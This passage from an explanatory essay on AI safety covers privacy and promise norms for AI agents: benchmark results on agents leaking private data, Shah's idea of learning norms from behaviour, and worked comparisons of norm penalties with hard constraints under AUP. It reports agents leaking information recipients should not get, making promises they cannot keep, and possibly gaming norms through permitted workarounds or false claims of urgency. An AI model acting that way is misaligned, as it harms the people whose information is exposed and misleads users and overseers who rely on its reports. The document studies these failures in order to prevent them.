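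Wang and Zhang first asked models whether sharing an image would be appropriate, then had them carry out the task. Qwen3-VL-30B, an open-weight model, classified 90% of the most detailed cases correctly. But when it carried out the task, it shared the image in 97.4% of the appropriate cases and leaked it in 91.6% of the inappropriate ones, so the norm hardly affected what it did. GPT-5 did better, sharing the image in 92.0% of the appropriate cases and leaking it in 56.9% of the inappropriate ones.

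A tester needs both the appropriate and the inappropriate case in each pair, because a remedy that reduces leaks can also stop a model from sharing when it should. When Wang and Zhang told Mistral-Large-3 to reason step by step before sharing, its rate of leaking images fell from 82.1% to 8.6%, but its rate of appropriate sharing also fell, from 97.3% to 13.4%. A prompt that asked specifically about privacy norms reduced leaks less, to 29.6%, but kept appropriate sharing at 92.0%.

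These pairs are less tightly matched than the letter pair. The recipient, the purpose and the surrounding story can all change together, so the benchmark can't always show which of them a model responded to. GPT-4o both wrote the cases and judged the results, although people checked a sample of 50 stories.

Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, tested agents that work across a user's messages, calendar, to-do list and other applications. In 117 scenarios, the agent had to share some information and withhold other items that were unsuitable for the recipient. In one run, a user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to send Nora, an acquaintance, the remaining items on a to-do list. The model sent all 12, including four that she shouldn't have received.

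On average, the 15 agents leaked something in 67.9% of scenarios, with rates from 13.7% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 98.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the best at including the information the task required, so success at the task was a poor guide to whether an agent would leak. Goel and Gurevych searched for scenarios likely to cause leaks, so the averages don't estimate how often agents leak in ordinary use.

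Both benchmarks test what information an agent shares, so neither would detect an agent that opens the private letter, closes it and tells nobody. To detect that, a tester would have to log which files the agent opens and compare them with its permissions.

The benchmark of Tang and colleagues lets a tester check promises without waiting to see whether, say, a reminder arrives. Its checker compares a single reply with the agent's tools. If the agent promises a reminder but has no scheduler, the checker flags the promise as empty. It also flags the promise if the agent has a scheduler but doesn't call it. It doesn't compare the details, so a reminder set for the wrong day would pass.

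### Shah's proposal

Once a tester finds that a penalty misses a wrong, the designer can add a norm check. The check takes a proposed act and its circumstances and returns whether the act would break a norm. Its rules can come from the designer or from evidence about how people behave.

Rohin Shah proposed the second approach, in which AI systems infer human norms and follow them. He divides the problem of learning human values into learning what to do and learning what not to do. He argues that ordinary AI research will keep making systems better at learning what to do, while catastrophes come from systems that haven't learned what not to do. Children, for example, learn early not to litter or take other people's things. Someone who hires a cleaner expects the cleaner not to break the vases on purpose, although the contract doesn't mention vases.

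Shah contrasts this with impact measures, which define what not to do instead of learning it. A reader objected that AUP doesn't list forbidden acts, since it only makes the agent avoid large changes in power. Shah replied that he mostly meant that AUP isn't learned. He accepted that the penalty can still depend on properties of the world.

AUP's score for opening the private letter can change if the letter becomes more useful to the agent or harder to reach. The score would stay the same if the agent watched a thousand people ask before opening each other's letters, although a system that learns norms could use that evidence.

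Shah thinks norms may be easier to learn than values. People find it hard to say what they value, but they generally pick up their society's norms. Norms also belong to groups. A driver may not care whether everyone drives on the left or the right, but needs to know which side the others use. Shah hopes that following norms might be enough to prevent catastrophe while people stay in charge and decide what they want in the long run, though he doesn't claim it would make a system share human values.

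### Learning a norm from behavior

One method Shah suggests is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people seem to want or avoid from what they do. If a vase stands unbroken beside a busy path, people have probably been carefully walking around it. Shah's research has shown that a version of this method can draw such conclusions.

The agent can infer a norm about the vase from the state of the room, but not one about the letter, because a letter looks the same whether or not somebody has read it. For the letter, it has to observe people's choices. Suppose an employee needs a figure from a colleague's private folder. Opening the folder takes one minute and asking the colleague takes three. The agent considers two hypotheses: either there is no norm and only time matters, or there is a norm and opening the folder without asking counts as five extra minutes. It also assumes that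 people usually choose the option with the lower total but sometimes don't, with each option's probability proportional to e^(−t), where t is its total in minutes.

| What the employee does | Probability if there is no norm | Probability if there is a norm |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the folder | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| Asks the colleague | 0.12 | 0.95 |

Suppose the agent initially considers the hypotheses equally likely and then sees one employee ask. The probability that there is a norm rises to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.12) = 0.89. If a second employee also asks, it rises to 0.98. Asking is evidence of a norm because it takes two extra minutes that the employees could have saved.

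The same reasoning would go badly wrong with the Korean users of shared chatbot accounts, since most of those interviewed had looked at other people's chats. From their choices alone, the agent would become almost certain that no norm exists, but when participants talked about norms, they often mentioned privacy. The agent therefore has to learn from what people say, including their complaints and apologies, as well as from what they do. Shah also expects systems to infer norms from both, with written laws as a starting point.

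The designer still has to use some judgement, because the agent can only learn norms that its hypotheses can express. If those hypotheses don't distinguish a colleague's private folder from a shared one, no amount of observation will teach the agent to ask before opening the private one. Similarly, the agent can't learn that people keep promises without a record of who promised what.

### A constraint or a second penalty

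A designer can use the verdict as a hard constraint, which removes every act that breaks a norm before the agent chooses. The agent then picks the best of the remaining acts by its usual measure, reward minus impact penalty. Alternatively, the designer can subtract a second penalty:

total reward = task reward − impact penalty − μ × N(a)

N(a) is 1 if act a breaks a norm and 0 if it doesn't, and μ sets how much a breach costs.

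At the five o'clock deadline, sending the report had an AUP score of 0.9, which lowers the agent's reward by 0.6 at λ = 0.67. Suppose the promise was a courtesy that earns no task reward, and the agent could use its last minute on another job that earns 0.8 and doesn't affect the vase or the report.

| What the agent does | AUP only | AUP and a norm penalty of 1 | AUP and a hard constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
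| Sends the report | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Does nothing | 0 | −1 | forbidden |
| Breaks the vase | −0.6 | −1.6 | forbidden |
| Finishes the other job | 0.8 | −0.2 | forbidden |

If there is no other job, an agent with only AUP does nothing and breaks its promise. Either form of the norm check makes it send the report. When the other job is available, the agent finishes that job under the norm penalty, because −0.2 is better than −0.6, but still sends the report under the constraint.

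The designer could raise μ above 1.4 to make the agent with the norm penalty send the report too. But unlike the constraint, μ needs adjusting when other parts of the formula change. If someone later raises λ to 2 to protect the vases, sending the report lowers the agent's score by 1.8, and μ has to exceed 2.6.

The constraint's weakness is that it ignores what would be lost by keeping the promise. If a colleague collapses at one minute to five and the agent could use that minute to call an ambulance, the constraint makes it send the report instead, unless the norm has an exception for emergencies. With a norm penalty, the agent calls the ambulance if the value of saving her outweighs the penalty. The constraint also doesn't determine what to do when every option is a breach, as could happen if the agent promised one colleague a report and promised another to keep a figure in it secret.

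Mistakes by the norm check also do more harm under a constraint than under a penalty. The spying classifier in the study by Mujtaba and colleagues found 97% of the labelled cases, but its published scores imply that only about 8% of the actions it flagged were spying. A constraint based on it would forbid more than eleven innocent acts for every act of spying. A penalty could instead be smaller when a breach is less probable.

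Goel and Gurevych found a similar problem when they had a second model remove unsuitable information from an agent's messages. Leaks fell from 37.7% to 10.2%, but the share of messages containing everything the task required fell from 63.3% to 22.5%. The filter wasn't given the task, so it also removed information that the recipient needed. Prompting the agent itself to consider the recipient or the privacy norms, or to read only what the task required, reduced leaks to 12.5–15.4% and made the messages more complete. A norm check should therefore be given the task and the recipient as well as the text, although an agent that checks its own messages may excuse its own violations.

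When Tang and colleagues' promise checker flags a reply, their system rewrites the reply instead of blocking it. Rewriting removed more failures than instructing the assistant to call the right tool or say no, and it led to fewer refusals of requests that the assistant could have carried out. An honest reply such as "I can't remind you, but your phone can" makes no promise that the assistant could break.

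A constraint seems better than a penalty for private files and lies, because the agent can nearly always leave a file closed or decline to answer. For files, the constraint has to apply before the agent reads anything. *Privacy Conductor* (2026), which enforces contextual integrity in a system that retrieves documents for a language model, assumes that limiting what reaches the model is more reliable than restricting what the model does afterwards. For promises, a large penalty is often safer than a constraint, because sometimes every option breaks a promise.

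### Limits of a norm check

Norms can conflict with each other. One of Shah's readers described a robot that finds someone trapped in a burning apartment but obeys the norm against entering a home without an invitation. People resolve most such conflicts without a written rule, so a system that learns from their behavior may learn which norm takes priority. It will have less evidence to learn from when the people concerned disagree, as the married couple in the Korean study did about reading each other's chats. In that case, the cautious choice is to ask the person whose information it is.

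Norms also change. Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, argues that a fixed document such as a constitution can't be enough, because societies keep revising their shared judgements about what is acceptable. AI systems should be able to follow those changes. Shah agrees that norms vary across time and place, and worries that powerful AI could change technology faster than people can form the new norms it requires. A norm check therefore needs regular updating, and someone has to decide whose judgements count.

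An agent may also find a permitted way to get the result that a norm was meant to prevent. An agent forbidden to open a rival's letter might search the whole drive for the word "resignation" and learn what it wanted by seeing whether the letter appears in the results. Shah said it was too early to say how serious this danger would be. He thought such workarounds very likely if designers fix the norms once and for all, but perhaps manageable if the norms keep up with changes in the world. Stating the norm in terms of information would also help, because it would then forbid learning what the letter contains as well as opening it.

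Some breaches are justified, such as breaking a promise when keeping it would do harm. Exceptions for emergencies cover the clear cases, and a finite penalty allows for some of the others. But both give the agent an incentive to call another job urgent to justify a breach. The designer can reduce this risk by having the agent report each breach to the person it let down and checking those reports against a log that the agent can't edit.

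Finally, the impact penalty is worth keeping after adding a norm check, because the check may miss serious damage that no norm covers yet. Suppose an agent can finish its work faster by using a setting that permanently disables the building's backup batteries. If nobody has thought of doing this, there may be no rule against it and no behavior to learn from. RR would register the loss because the agent could no longer reach any state with working batteries, and AUP would register it if the batteries affected enough of the auxiliary goals.
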